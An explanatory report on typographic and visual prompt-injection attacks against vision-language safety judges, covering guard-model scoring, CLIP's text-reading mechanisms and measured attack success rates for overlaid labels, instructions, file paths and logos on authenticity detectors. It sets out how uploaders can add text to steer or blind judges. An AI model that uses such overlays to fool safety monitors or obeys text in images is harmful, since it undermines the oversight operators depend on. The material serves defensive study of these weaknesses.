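# Text embedded in images as an attack on vision-based safety judges

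## What does a vision-based safety judge do, and who can write on what it sees?

A vision-language model (VLM) is an AI model that takes images and text as input and usually answers in text. Part of the model converts a picture into a sequence of numerical units, and a language model then processes these together with the typed words. Companies use VLMs to describe photographs, read documents, operate computers and act as judges. A safety judge is a model that outputs a verdict or score on whether content is safe or acceptable. Some are general VLMs with a judging prompt. Others are guard models, which developers have fine-tuned for the task, usually with a fixed list of harms and a fixed output format.

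VLMs read the words in a picture as well as recognising its objects, so text in the picture can mislead them. In a typographic attack, someone places readable text in an image to make a model misjudge it. If the text is an instruction addressed to the model, the attack is a visual prompt injection. This is a particular problem for safety judges because the person who supplies the image is often the one with the most to gain from the verdict.

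### Three judging jobs

The simplest job is to moderate a single image. Platforms receive far more pictures than people can check, and Xu, Pan and colleagues point out in *SafeVision* (2025) that human review is expensive and exposes moderators to disturbing material. Their guard model takes the operator's policy as part of the prompt and returns a label, with or without an explanation. *ShieldGemma 2* (2025) describes a guard model that Google built to screen the output of image generators and the pictures that users feed to VLMs. Its input is the image, followed by one written policy, such as a ban on explicit sexual depictions, and a question about whether the image violates it. The answer must start with "Yes" or "No". Google fine-tuned the model for three policies (sexual content, dangerous content and violence), but operators can write others.

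A picture in a conversation is harder to judge, because its meaning depends on what the user asks about it. *Llama Guard 3 Vision* (Chi, Karn and colleagues, 2024) describes the format Meta devised for this job. The guard model receives four things in every request. The guidelines are numbered descriptions of thirteen unsafe categories, from violent crimes to false information about elections. The classification type specifies whether to judge the user's messages or the assistant's replies. The conversation contains the user's image and the text from both sides. The output format specifies the answer as either "safe", or "unsafe" followed on a new line by the violated categories.

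The operator writes the guidelines, the classification type and the output format. The user supplies the image, including any words in it. The model receives all of this as one input. During training, Meta's team randomly left out categories that an example did not violate and shuffled the numbering of the rest, so that the model would use the guidelines in its prompt instead of a memorised list. Even without an attacker, the model catches a smaller share of harmful prompts than of harmful responses, 62% against 92% on Meta's internal test. Chi and colleagues attribute the gap to ambiguity, as when a user asks how to buy "this" while showing a picture of several objects, only some of them dangerous.

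Later guard models build on the same basic arrangement. Meta's Llama Guard 4, according to *GuardReasoner-Omni* (2026), merges the company's separate text and image guards into one model. NVIDIA says its Nemotron guard for images and text moderates both sides of a conversation, labelling the request and the response separately. *SingGuard* (2026), from the Chinese company Ant Group, is meant for companies whose rules differ between products and regions, and checks content rule by rule against a policy the operator supplies at run time. Mistral's *Introducing Shieldstral* (2026) similarly argues that operators of its small guard model should write the policy as a plain question, because the same content can be acceptable in a cybersecurity research tool and harmful on a mental-health platform. *SafeAtlas-VL* adds graded scores and judges the image, the request and the response separately.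 *ProGuard* (2025) argues that earlier image-and-text guards still lean towards text in their lists of harms and their training data.

A newer job for judges is checking the screen in front of a web agent, which carries out a user's task by looking at pages, clicking and typing. Some judges assess the agent's next action. The guard in *WebGuard* (2025) takes a screenshot and a proposed action and labels the risk SAFE, LOW or HIGH. In *OSGuard* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate a desktop computer, a model receives the user's task, the proposed plan and the current screen, and decides whether to allow or block the plan. *MobileGrail* (2026) does this kind of check on the phone, with a model small enough to run there.

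Other judges look at the text on the screen. Lee and Choi (2026), in *Beyond the Verdict*, give a VLM the user's typed instruction and a screenshot, and ask whether any text in the screenshot would divert the agent from that instruction. The verdict is "divergent" or "aligned". The same on-screen command can be divergent under one instruction and aligned under another, so the VLM can't judge it from the screenshot alone. Anthropic's browser agent, Claude in Chrome, uses one classifier on incoming content and another on every action before the agent carries it out.

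Systems also differ in the input they receive. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) distinguishes agents that receive only a screenshot from agents that also receive an indexed list of the page's interactive elements, such as buttons and links. A judge that receives only a screenshot has no other description of the page to check it against.

### From an answer to a score

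Many judges produce a score before a verdict. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Multimodal LLM Judges* (Wang, Pang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three ways to get this score from a VLM: the probability of one answer token, the combined answers to many small questions, and a rating that the model writes in its reply.

Mistral's technical report, *Shieldstral* (2026), gives a clear example of token probability. Each request contains an instruction, a yes/no question (whether the content promotes violence, say) and the content itself. Before a language model produces a word, it assigns a raw score to every candidate. Shieldstral keeps only the raw scores for "yes" and "no". If these are y and n, the safety score is

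s = e^y / (e^y + e^n)

and the content counts as a violation when s passes 0.5. The formula is equivalent to s = 1 / (1 + e^(n − y)), so only the gap between the two raw scores matters. A gap of 2 in favour of "yes" gives a score of 0.88. If something in the image shifts the gap to 2 in favour of "no", the score drops to 0.12 and the content passes. *ShieldGemma 2* uses nearly the same ratio, with two extra constants that adjust how extreme the scores become, and leaves operators free to move the threshold.

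Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) found in *MLLM-as-a-Judge for Image Safety without Human Labeling* that VLMs fail on long rules even when they can answer questions about the parts. Their method, CLUE, therefore splits each rule into preconditions. For example, it splits a ban on showing people or animals with bloody injuries that seem about to kill them into three: people or animals are visible, the body has visible, bloody injuries, and the injuries seem to cause imminent death. The model answers "Yes" or "No" to a question about each precondition, and CLUE scores the answers by token probability. Where a score is inconclusive, CLUE uses written reasoning, which is slower. The image breaks the rule only if all the preconditions are met.

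This logic favours attackers who want to get a gory picture past the rule. They need to turn only one necessary answer to "No", whereas an attacker who wants a harmless picture blocked needs every necessary answer to be "Yes". CLUE also corrects for the model's prior bias by comparing each score with the score the model gives when it receives no image. This doesn't protect against words in the picture, because removing the picture removes the words too.

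Asking for a written rating constrains the judge's output the least. The prompt contains the policy and a request for a number, and software extracts the number from the model's reply. This works with commercial models whose token probabilities are not available, which is why Lee and Choi ask every model for a score from 0 to 100. They also require the model to write its reasons before its verdict, so the verdict can depend on what it wrote about the page.

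### What the attacker controls

A threat model is a set of assumptions about an attacker's powers. Here the attacker can change anything in the image, but not the policy, the judging prompt or the model. Wang, Pang and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the policy and the prompt, because developers tend to publish them. Many attacks on image models also require the model's weights, which the attacker uses to compute tiny changes to the pixels. Typographic attacks are much easier to carry out. Lee, Kim and Lee observe in *Typographic Attack Against VLM-based AI-generated Image Detection* (2026) that standard image-editing tools are enough.

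In image moderation the attacker is the uploader, in a conversation it is usually the user, and on the web it is a stranger. A user who attacks in a conversation also types the accompanying messages, and so has rather more control than the threat model specifies. Anthropic treats every page, advertisement and embedded document that a browser agent encounters as a possible carrier of instructions, and gives the example of an email with commands in white text that the recipient cannot see. White text on a perfectly white background does not show up in a screenshot, so an attacker needs at least a faint difference in colour to influence a judge that sees only pixels.

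Attackers can add text to an image to steer a judge towards the verdict they want. The text may work as evidence, which the judge takes as information about the image (such as a caption that claims a trustworthy source), or as a command, which the judge takes as an order to itself. The distinction matters for defence because a judge that ignores every order may still accept a false caption.

Blinding means making a judge miss content that a person would see. In *Beautiful Images, Toxic Words*, Kumar, Dziedzic and colleagues (2025) used optical character recognition (OCR), which converts text in an image into typed characters, and passed the result to a classifier for toxic language. The classifier gave some images with small spelling errors toxicity scores below 0.1, although human observers could still recognise the words as offensive. The image generators had misspelled the words by accident,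 but an attacker could do so deliberately.

A wrong verdict can let a harmful item pass or block a harmless one. Most research concerns harmful items that pass, and Chi and colleagues remark in a footnote that blocking safe conversations does not seem a useful goal for an attacker. Shi, Yin and colleagues (2026) disagree in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf*, which describes an attacker who spreads innocent-looking pictures on public sites. People download the pictures and use them in ordinary requests, the guard model rejects the requests, and the service loses its users' trust. Some users may switch the safeguard off. Their attack alters pixels and adds no text, but the same motive applies to text attacks. The footnote is right about users who attack their own conversations, since few people want their own requests refused. It is much less convincing when a third party supplies the image, as on a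 web page, because a rival or a vandal might want an agent to stop.

### Counting successes

Researchers usually report the attack success rate (ASR), the share of attempts that produce the attacker's result. But judges also make mistakes when no one is attacking them. In Meta's robustness tests, Llama Guard 3 Vision passed 21% of harmful prompts as safe without an attack. A study that counted every harmful prompt marked "safe" as a successful attack would wrongly include those errors.

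One solution is to count only the items that the judge gets right when they are clean. Lee and colleagues do this in their study of VLMs that decide whether a picture is a photograph or AI-generated. This excludes errors the judge would have made without the attack, but it also makes weak judges hard to compare with strong ones. In one of their tests, an overlaid directive to call a fake image real had an ASR of 34% against Ivy, a specialised detector, and 48% against GLM-4.6V-Flash, a general VLM, in its direct-answer mode. Although the ASR was higher against GLM, the attack changed about 336 of Ivy's verdicts and only 46 of GLM's, because Ivy had recognised 998 of the 1,000 clean fakes and GLM only 95. GLM had called the other 905 clean fakes real or given no valid answer.

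| Judge | Fakes recognised when clean, of 1,000 | ASR over recognised fakes | Verdicts changed, of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ivy | 998 | 34% | 336 |
| GLM-4.6V-Flash, direct mode | 95 | 48% | 46 |

The number of attempts also matters. Anthropic reported that 1.4% of attacks on its Claude Opus 4.5 browser agent with improved safeguards succeeded when the attacker had 100 attempts per environment. If each attempt were an independent draw at that rate, the chance of at least one success in 100 would be 1 − 0.986^100, or about 76%. The true figure is probably lower, because successes tend to cluster in a few weak environments, but it is certainly higher than 1.4%. Newer results look far better. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports no successes across 129 browser scenarios for Opus 5, and 2.0% after 15 attempts in a more general test by the security firm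 Gray Swan. All of these rates are for agents resisting instructions, so they don't measure how well a judge reaches a verdict.

### Why a judge cannot disregard text

A judge that ignored the words in images would fail at much of its work, because threats and slurs are often nothing but words. In memes, as *Beyond Hate* (2026) notes, the harm frequently comes from the way text and picture interact. *Is GPT-4o mini Blinded by its Own Safety Filters?* (2025) repeats the standard example of a compliment about how someone smells, which is harmless until it appears over a picture of a skunk.

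*The Hateful Memes Challenge* (2020), from Facebook, built a dataset around this problem. It pairs each hateful meme with a version made harmless by replacing either the picture or the caption, so a model that looks at only one of the two cannot tell the versions apart. *A Multimodal Framework for the Detection of Hateful Memes* (2020) reports that 40% of the memes in the development and test sets are hateful through the combination of text and picture, and 10% through the text or the picture alone. We can learn little about memes in general from these shares, because they reflect the design of the challenge, but they show that a judge has to be able to interpret text and picture together.

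Kumar and colleagues tested three detectors on AI-generated pictures containing written insults, slurs and sexual terms. On pictures from the FLUX generator, two detectors designed for visual scenes flagged 16% and 46%, while OCR followed by a text classifier flagged 91%. On pictures from SDXL, an older generator, the OCR method flagged only 50%, probably partly because the lettering was garbled. OCR alone also misses the visual context. For example, "yellow fever" names a disease on a hospital wall but can be a sexual slur next to a picture of certain people. *ShieldGemma 2*, from Google, places harm that arises from a picture and its overlaid text together outside its detector's scope.

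Judging screens is mostly reading, so the prompt in *MobileGrail* lets the judge use on-screen text but tries to limit its role with the rule that screen content is "evidence, never instructions". The rule is sensible, but it requires models trained to obey written text to make a fine distinction between using text as evidence and obeying it. *SingGuard* explicitly treats safety classification as an instruction-following task, in which the judge must follow the policy in its prompt and refuse to follow text in the image. Some developers try to train models to do this with an instruction hierarchy, which ranks whose instructions a model obeys and puts text found in content last. But a false caption contains no instruction, so the hierarchy doesn't help the judge decide whether to trust it.

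## Why do words in an image change what a model concludes?

Researchers first studied this problem closely in CLIP, a model that OpenAI released in January 2021. CLIP scores how well an image matches each of several candidate captions, and the user takes the best match as the answer. Many later VLMs include CLIP's image-processing half, so its errors are a natural place to start.

### How CLIP learns to read

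CLIP consists of two neural networks. One converts an image into a vector (a list of several hundred numbers), and the other converts a caption into a vector of the same length. OpenAI trained them together on 400 million captioned images from the internet, using a method called contrastive training. For each batch of image-caption pairs, this method adjusts the networks so that each image's vector points in nearly the same direction as its own caption's vector and away from the vectors of the other captions in the batch. Nobody specifies which features of an image the networks should use, so training reinforces any feature that helps identify the right caption, including writing in the image.

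Text in a training image often helps a model match the image to its caption. *Parrot Captions Teach CLIP to Spot Text* (2023) found text in 54.6% of the images it examined from LAION-2B, a public dataset that groups outside OpenAI have used to train their own versions of CLIP. About 60% of the captions for the images with text repeated at least one visible word exactly. A model could therefore improve its matching on roughly a third of all image-caption pairs just by reading. OpenAI has not released the data it used to train CLIP, and the share there may differ.

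To classify a picture, the user writes one caption for each possible answer. CLIP computes the cosine similarity between the image's vector and each caption's vector, multiplies it by a scale factor, and converts the results into probabilities with a function called softmax. With two captions, similarities s₁ and s₂ and a scale factor of 100, the first caption's probability is

p₁ = e^(100·s₁) / (e^(100·s₁) + e^(100·s₂))

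Suppose, using invented numbers, that a photograph of an apple has a similarity of 0.27 to "an apple" and 0.22 to "an iPod". The scale factor turns the gap of 0.05 into 5, which gives the apple a probability of about 99.3%. If someone sticks a label reading "iPod" on the fruit and the similarities change to 0.24 and 0.31, the apple's probability falls to about 0.1%. Neither similarity moved by more than 0.09, but the probabilities depend only on the gap, as with the yes/no scores of a guard model, and the scale factor magnifies it.

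### The apple and the iPod

Alec Radford, who developed CLIP, had noticed that the model was learning to read. Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) looked for the mechanism in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* and found single neurons that respond to the same concept in photographs, drawings and writing. One responds to spiders, Spider-Man and an image of the word "spider". Another responds to both piggy banks and dollar signs, and the team used it to make CLIP classify a dog as a piggy bank. When they attached a handwritten "iPod" note to an apple, CLIP classified the apple as an iPod. OpenAI's *Multimodal neurons* called these "typographic attacks" and pointed out that they require only pen and paper.

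To measure how often this attack works, Goh and colleagues overlaid text at eight fixed positions on 1,000 photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled pictures. They counted an attack as successful if it changed CLIP's top answer to the target class. For four target classes, the success rate ranged from 36.4% (piggy bank) to 95.4% (waste container), with text that changed 7% to 8% of the pixels. They had searched for words that worked well, so an arbitrary word would probably do worse.

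Text in an image can also make a model more accurate, if the text is true. In *Pixels still beat text* (2021), Stanislav Fort pasted handwritten stickers with the correct class name onto the test images of CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, and CLIP's accuracy rose from 87.37% to 100%. The same ability to read text leads the model to wrong answers when the text is false.

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher at DeepMind, objected to the conclusion that CLIP mistakes the apple for an iPod, because the test requires CLIP to complete a caption with a single class name and no class is called "apple with a note on it". *Unveiling Typographic Deceptions* (Cheng, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) supports this objection. With fuller captions, including one for a cat with the word "dog" written on it, CLIP could separate the animal from the writing. In the invented example above, a third caption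 for an apple with an "iPod" label would take about 99.3% of the probability if its similarity were 0.36.

The objection is right about what information CLIP extracts, but that is little help to anyone who runs a safety judge. Many guard models choose between two verdicts and have no option for a dangerous picture with a reassuring label, so the model has to resolve the conflict itself.

### Separating written words from objects

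Materzyńska, Torralba and Bau (2022), in *Disentangling visual and written concepts in CLIP*, suggested that networks also confuse words with objects because product names and signs usually appear next to the things they name, so training gives a network little reason to keep the two apart. They tested this by using only CLIP's image network to match photographs of places to images of written place names. It matched 15.6% of the photographs to the right name, against less than 0.3% by chance, so CLIP gives similar vectors to an image of the word "playground" and a photograph of a playground.

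But CLIP could also read strings of random letters. Choosing from 20,000 typed strings, it picked the correct one for 61.8% of images of nonsense strings and 76.4% of images of real words. Nonsense has no meaning for CLIP to rely on, so at least part of its reading must be separate from its recognition of objects. The team used this separation to train a projection, a matrix that maps CLIP's vectors into a smaller space, to keep information about objects and discard spelling. Accuracy rose from 49.4% to 77.2% on 180 photographs of objects with false labels attached, but fell from 56.7% to 50.4% on ordinary ImageNet pictures.

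*Dyslexify* (Hufe, Venhoff et al., 2025) traced how CLIP reads text in images to particular parts of the network. The versions of CLIP it studied divide an image into square patches and represent each patch as a token, a vector that the network updates layer by layer. An extra token, called CLS, collects information from the patches and becomes the vector for the whole image. Attention heads move this information, each assigning weights to the tokens and copying more from those with higher weights.

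The team first asked at which layer written words reach the CLS token. They overlaid a wrong class name on each picture in ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, and trained two simple classifiers on the CLS token at every layer, one to predict the object and one to predict the word. Accuracy for the object rose gradually, while accuracy for the word stayed low through the early layers, jumped in the second half of the network and passed 99% by the last layer in every model.

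Next they looked for the attention heads responsible. They took 10,000 photographs with almost no text, added words along the bottom, and measured how much of each head's attention to the patches fell on the words. Most heads did not attend more to the words, but a few scored more than two standard deviations above the average. All of these were in the second half of the network, and accuracy for the word jumped only after them.

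A head that attends to text doesn't necessarily cause the misclassification, so the researchers also changed the attention in the suspect heads. In each one, the CLS token divides its attention between the patches and itself. The researchers fixed the share that went to itself at a value α, scaled the attention to the patches so that it added up to 1 − α, and varied α from 0 to 1. Raising α made CLIP less likely to answer with the overlaid word, and lowering it made the attack stronger. Because they changed nothing else, this is good evidence that these heads carry the written word into the final vector.

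The resulting defence goes through the heads in order of their attention to text and sets a head's contribution to the CLS token to zero if this improves accuracy on the typographic pictures. It stops before accuracy on ordinary pictures drops by a percentage point. The method needs no retraining and switches off at most about a tenth of the heads. The table gives accuracy in per cent for five sizes of CLIP. Its last column shows results for a simpler alternative, which finds text with OCR software and blurs it.

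| Model | Heads switched off | Ordinary pictures, before and after | Typographic pictures, before and after | Typographic pictures, text blurred instead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 8 of 144 | 74.36 → 75.00 | 46.94 → 66.84 | 68.52 |
| ViT-L | 29 of 288 | 79.76 → 79.52 | 51.90 → 72.22 | 75.12 |
| ViT-H | 24 of 384 | 83.74 → 83.40 | 54.08 → 75.34 | 79.98 |
| ViT-G | 29 of 480 | 83.24 → 82.58 | 46.70 → 68.76 | 79.56 |
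| ViT-bigG | 26 of 576 | 85.06 → 84.72 | 61.90 → 78.64 | 80.84 |

The largest gain was 22.06 percentage points, for ViT-G, and no model lost as much as one point on ordinary pictures. The method also helped a CLIP model that doctors might use to assess skin lesions. False labels had cut its accuracy on one melanoma dataset from 84.1% to 62.1%, and switching off the heads raised it to 81.4%.

This is convincing as a demonstration of cause but weaker as a defence, since blurring the text worked better for all five models. Both methods also take away the words, which would rule them out for most safety judges. Hufe and colleagues report that their altered models lost between 8 and 30 percentage points on a word-recognition test, and they advise against using these models where reading matters. Later work, such as *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization*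 (2026), still starts from the idea of a small reading circuit that developers can isolate.

### What changes when the model writes its answer

A generative VLM has to combine the picture with a question. In LLaVA, a widely studied open model, CLIP's image network turns the patches into vectors, and a projection layer then converts them into the format the language model uses for words. *Multimodal Neurons in Pretrained Text-Only Transformers* (Schwettmann, 2023) describes the common arrangement as a form of prefix-tuning, in which vectors computed from the image go in front of the text. The language model therefore processes the image vectors and the typed words as a single sequence.

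This is why Dyslexify may not carry over to LLaVA. It blocks written words from reaching the CLS token, but LLaVA also uses the patch tokens, which still contain the words.

A judge model has trouble distinguishing the operator's words from words in an image. Developers can mark where the operator's policy and the image begin and end, but the markers don't force the model to give the words inside them more or less authority. As the sequence passes through the layers, attention heads mix information from many tokens, so a sentence from the image can influence the answer in much the same way as a sentence from the prompt. Nothing in the architecture reliably labels information as the operator's, so the model has to learn that distinction in training.

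Two papers disagree somewhat about how much models rely on the same attention heads to process text in images and text in the prompt. *How Do Large Vision-Language Models See Text in Image?* (Baek, Chang and colleagues, 2025) identifies "OCR heads" that concentrate on the image patches containing words, and proposes that these work independently of the heads that copy words from the prompt. *From Retrieval to Recognition* (2026) finds that the two groups overlap in two generations of Alibaba's Qwen models, and concludes that reading text in images draws on a general ability to copy. If the later result holds more widely, developers can't switch off reading from images without also damaging the model's use of its prompt.

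Putting a language model behind the image network helps, but it doesn't remove the vulnerability. Cheng and colleagues found that LLaVA could often tell an object from the writing on it when CLIP, with the same image network and short captions, could not. Typographic text still lowered the performance of the VLMs they studied by 42.07% on average across tests of object recognition, colour, counting and common sense. Prompts that asked for more detail about the picture reduced the loss to 13.90%.

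### Why text often wins a conflict

Models don't always favour text over images. In *How Do Vision-Language Models Process Conflicting Information Across Modalities?*, Hua, Yun and Pavlick (2025) paired pictures with false captions, such as a dog with a caption about a cat, and asked models about one or the other. Some models leaned towards the caption and others towards the picture. Particular attention heads could shift this preference.

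Barua, Mahowald and Rudman (2026), in *Vision-Language Models Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers*, offer an explanation that covers both cases. They gave four VLMs a question, a picture that supported one answer and a typed passage that supported another. They also made the sources less reliable by blurring the picture or replacing words in the passage. For each question they measured which answer the model favoured with only the passage, with only the picture and with neither, and used these measurements to predict its preference when it had both:

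s = β_T·e_T + β_V·e_V + π₀

Here, s is the log-odds of the passage's answer, so a positive value means the model favours that answer. The terms e_T and e_V are the strength of the evidence from the text and the picture, and π₀ is the model's preference before it has either. The weights β_T and β_V capture any general bias towards one source. The researchers fitted the weights on cases where they degraded at most one source, then tested the formula on cases where they degraded both. It explained between 80% and 86% of the variation in three of the models and 69% in the fourth.

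The formula separates the strength of the text from the model's general preference for text, which earlier work had not distinguished. Suppose the text evidence is 3, the picture evidence is −2, there is no prior preference, and the weights are 0.8 for text and 1 for vision. The sum is 0.8 × 3 − 2 = 0.4, which gives the text's answer a probability of about 60%, even though the model gives more weight to pictures. Barua and colleagues conclude that the "blind faith in text" that Deng and colleagues described in 2025 mostly reflects stronger textual evidence. This is plausible because a sentence can state an answer outright, while a picture needs interpretation.

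*Mechanisms of Prompt-Induced Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that when a prompt gave the wrong number of objects in a picture, models corrected the error if there were few objects but stopped doing so as the number grew. Counting many objects is harder, so the evidence from the picture is weaker. *Which Source Wins?* (2026) likewise argues that how much a model relies on each source depends on the task. If words inside pictures have the same effect, a false label should mislead a judge most when the rest of the picture doesn't easily show whether the label is true, as with a photograph's authenticity, and least when the harm is obvious.

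That last step needs care because the conflicting text in these experiments was in the prompt, not the picture. In *Feature Competition and Its Representational Origins in Vision–Language Models*, Teker, Xiao and colleagues (2026) put the conflict inside the image. They used the Stroop task from psychology, in which people name the ink colour of a word such as RED printed in blue. On 90 images where the word and ink disagreed, CLIP identified the word 97.8% of the time and the ink colour only 20%. When the team replaced the colour words with nonsense words, about 78% of CLIP's answers matched the ink. CLIP can evidently detect the colour, but a meaningful word overrides it.

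Inside CLIP, the vectors for words were about twice as long as those for ink colours and easier to tell apart. Replacing the word component of an image's vector changed CLIP's preference for every pair of words tested, while replacing the ink component changed it for only 37% of the pairs.

Most of the six generative VLMs in the study also favoured the written word over the ink colour, although the main question, "What color is the word in this image?", is ambiguous enough to explain some of that. A clearer test used Qwen2-VL, the most capable of the six. It was right on 60% of the conflicting images when a short prompt asked for the ink colour. Accuracy fell to 31.1% with a longer prompt that also told it to ignore the written word. Teker and colleagues suggest that mentioning the word may draw attention to it. Accuracy with their nine other prompts ranged from 24% to 97%, so the result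 for any one wording is weak evidence. All six models date from 2024 or earlier and are a poor guide to the best current ones.

### Telling evidence from command

CLIP only compares vectors, so words in a picture can affect it only as evidence. Developers train generative VLMs to follow instructions, so words can influence them as evidence, as a command, or as both, and the verdict alone doesn't show which. For example, Lee and colleagues overlaid fake images with a directive that named the desired answer. A model could call such an image real because it obeyed the directive or because it took the word "real" as a description.

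Experimenters can separate these explanations by changing the text while keeping its size and position the same.

| Text in the image | What a change in the verdict would indicate |
|---|---|
| Random words or letters | The text covers something important, or any text distracts the model |
| A false label with no instruction | Text as evidence, if the effect exceeds that of random words |
| An instruction that names the desired verdict | Evidence, command or both |
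| An instruction to do an unrelated task | Text as command, if the model does the task |

In *QuISE*, Lu, Yin and Huang (2026) ran a version of the first comparison. They asked two open VLMs questions about 600 attacked images from three collections, including the SCAM dataset of Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues (2026). Average accuracy was 88.92% on the clean images and 57.08% on the attacked ones. Changing how the text looked, such as by rotating it or using another font, raised accuracy only to 64.64%. Changing what the text meant, or removing it, raised accuracy to 86.57%. The drop in accuracy therefore came mainly from the meaning of the words, and very little from the space they covered.

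In a second experiment, on 1,810 images, Lu and colleagues replaced the attack text with words that varied in their relevance to the question and to the picture. Words irrelevant to the question did little harm, whether or not they matched the picture. Words relevant to the question had a large effect, and accuracy was 10 to 12 percentage points higher when they also matched the picture. One would expect this if the model treats text as evidence about the question.

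These experiments test misleading words, not orders, so they can't show how readily a model obeys. The last row of the table is the cleanest test of that. Lu and colleagues mention earlier attacks of this kind, in which text in the image replaces the user's task with another. A model that switches tasks has not been misled about the picture, since the text made no claim about it. The third row, where the instruction names the verdict, is the least informative, although a particular verdict is what someone attacking a judge wants. If an experiment uses only such instructions, a developer can't tell from its success rate whether the judge needs to learn to ignore orders or to doubt captions.

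## How often does overlaid text change verdicts on authenticity and quality?

Developers can learn more from an experiment with several kinds of text. Lee and colleagues ran one in September 2026 on judges of authenticity. A false label should mislead these judges most, because a judge of image quality can usually check the picture itself, for instance by counting the flamingos.

### Real or AI-generated?

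The team tested seven VLMs on 1,250 real and 1,250 fake images from the Ivy-Fake dataset, and 909 real and 1,000 fake images from GenImage. Ivy, Veritas++ and BusterX++ are detectors trained for this task. Qwen3.8-24B and GLM-4.6V-Flash are general models that anyone can download, and GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 are commercial ones. The team ran BusterX++, Qwen and GLM in two modes, one where the model answers directly and one where it writes out its reasoning first.

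Each overlay was one line at the top of the picture, in letters about 6% as high as the image's shorter side. The class label was a single word naming the wrong answer, and the instruction was a short command to give that answer. The file path contained the word "real" or "fake". The attacker used the logo of Getty Images, a photo agency, to get the verdict "real" and the logo of Google's Gemini to get "fake". As a control, the team used two unrelated words, such as "piano basket", with the same number of characters as the instruction.

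The table shows the attack success rate (ASR) for four of the judges on Ivy-Fake. The first figure in each cell is the share of correctly recognised fakes that the judge called real after the text was added, and the second is the share of correctly recognised real images that it then called fake.

| | GPT-5.4 | Sonnet 5 | Qwen3.8, reasoning | Ivy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognised when clean, of 1,250 fakes / 1,250 real | 609 / 1,215 | 522 / 1,224 | 663 / 967 | 1,011 / 1,071 |
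| Random text | 3.94% / 6.67% | 6.90% / 8.91% | 14.63% / 24.61% | 21.46% / 0.19% |
| Class label | 45.16% / 32.92% | 37.16% / 60.95% | 68.78% / 87.07% | 34.12% / 17.18% |
| Instruction | 57.80% / 32.51% | 40.23% / 35.38% | 82.20% / 91.83% | 77.45% / 23.90% |
| File path | 17.41% / 79.51% | 13.79% / 97.39% | 22.17% / 99.17% | 56.58% / 9.62% |
| Logo | 45.98% / 41.40% | 31.80% / 30.80% | 45.55% / 74.77% | 69.73% / 0.28% |

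GPT-5.4 recognised 48.72% of the 1,250 fakes, or about 609. With the overlaid instruction, it called 57.80% of those real, or about 352. That left about 257 still recognised as fake, or 21% of the total. An attacker's fakes would therefore pass about 51% of the time without text and about 79% with the instruction, assuming the text didn't also lead GPT-5.4 to catch fakes it had missed.

The result for Sonnet 5 on real photographs is starker because its initial accuracy was nearly perfect. It recognised about 1,224 of the 1,250 clean photographs as real, but called about 1,192 of those fake when the overlaid text was a file path suggesting AI generation.

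Random text had much less effect on either model, so the meaning of the words must matter. The instruction gives the closest comparison because it is the same length as the random text. A file path is longer and covers more of the picture. But the paths for the two directions look nearly alike, and one overturned 97% of Sonnet 5's correct verdicts while the other overturned 14%. That difference is hard to explain by the space they cover.

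### Evidence or command?

The class label contains no instruction, so comparing it with the instruction overlay helps show whether the judges were following instructions. For Sonnet 5, the instruction added little. On fakes, the ASR was 37.16% for the label and 40.23% for the instruction, and on real photographs the label worked much better. A model that was mainly following instructions would be more affected by the instruction than by the label. Sonnet 5 seems to have treated the words as evidence, and may even have slightly discounted explicit instructions. The file path, the most effective overlay against it, contains no instruction either. Training a judge to ignore instructions in images would not obviously help against these overlays.

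Two of the specialised detectors, Ivy and Veritas++, behaved differently. On fakes, replacing the label with the instruction raised the attack success rate from 34.12% to 77.45% for Ivy and from 35.05% to 78.61% for Veritas++. These models may have learned in training to finish with an answer in a fixed form that the instruction resembles. The study doesn't test this, and if the models simply obeyed the instruction, that would explain the result equally well.

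The direction of the attack mattered as much as the kind of text. File paths generally worked best for making a photograph look fake, and instructions or logos for making a fake look real. In one example from Lee and colleagues, a model treated a path implying AI generation as evidence but treated a path implying authenticity as misleading. A sensible person might reason the same way, since people often want to pass off a fake as genuine and seldom want the reverse, but this reasoning fails when someone wants to discredit a real photograph.

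*Text Over Image* (2026) reports a similar effect for medical images that come with records. The study changed only the metadata accompanying each image. An explicit tag saying that the image was AI-generated cut accuracy on authentic images by 61.1% on average. Although this text was beside the image rather than in it, it also served as evidence of where the image came from.

A judge that gives labels and logos this much weight lets uploaders choose the verdict, because they can add the text themselves. Giving them some weight is arguably reasonable, since most labels and agency logos are accurate, and a person who saw a picture with a Getty logo might also be more inclined to think it real. Lee and colleagues did not test people, so we can't say how much worse the models are.

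The commercial models' results on GenImage were broadly similar to those on Ivy-Fake. The instruction overturned 51.67% of GPT-5.4's correct verdicts on fakes, and the Getty logo overturned 58.92%. The file path overturned 94.99% of Sonnet 5's correct verdicts on real photographs. Some other judges had very different results on the two collections. The instruction overturned 77.45% of Ivy's correct verdicts on Ivy-Fake fakes but 33.67% on GenImage fakes, nearly all of which Ivy recognises without added text.

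This fits the formula of Barua, Mahowald and Rudman, in which text has less effect when the picture gives stronger evidence. In eight of the ten configurations (four models in one mode and three in two), the instruction had a lower ASR on the collection whose fakes the judge recognised better. The exceptions were Sonnet 5 and Qwen3.8 in direct mode. For Veritas++, the difference was under one percentage point.

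Attackers would not need to design the text very carefully. Moving it made little difference to Ivy and Veritas++, although smaller or fainter text worked less well and translation weakened some overlays. Compressing or shrinking the attacked images raised the attack success rate, probably because these changes also damage the visual signs of a fake.

### When the text is true

Lee and colleagues also tested whether overlaid text could correct wrong verdicts. They collected 100 images that Ivy misjudged without overlays and 100 that Veritas++ did, then added text supporting the right answer. The instruction corrected 74% of Ivy's errors, and the class label corrected 61% of Veritas++'s. Random text corrected 38% of Ivy's errors and 15% of Veritas++'s.

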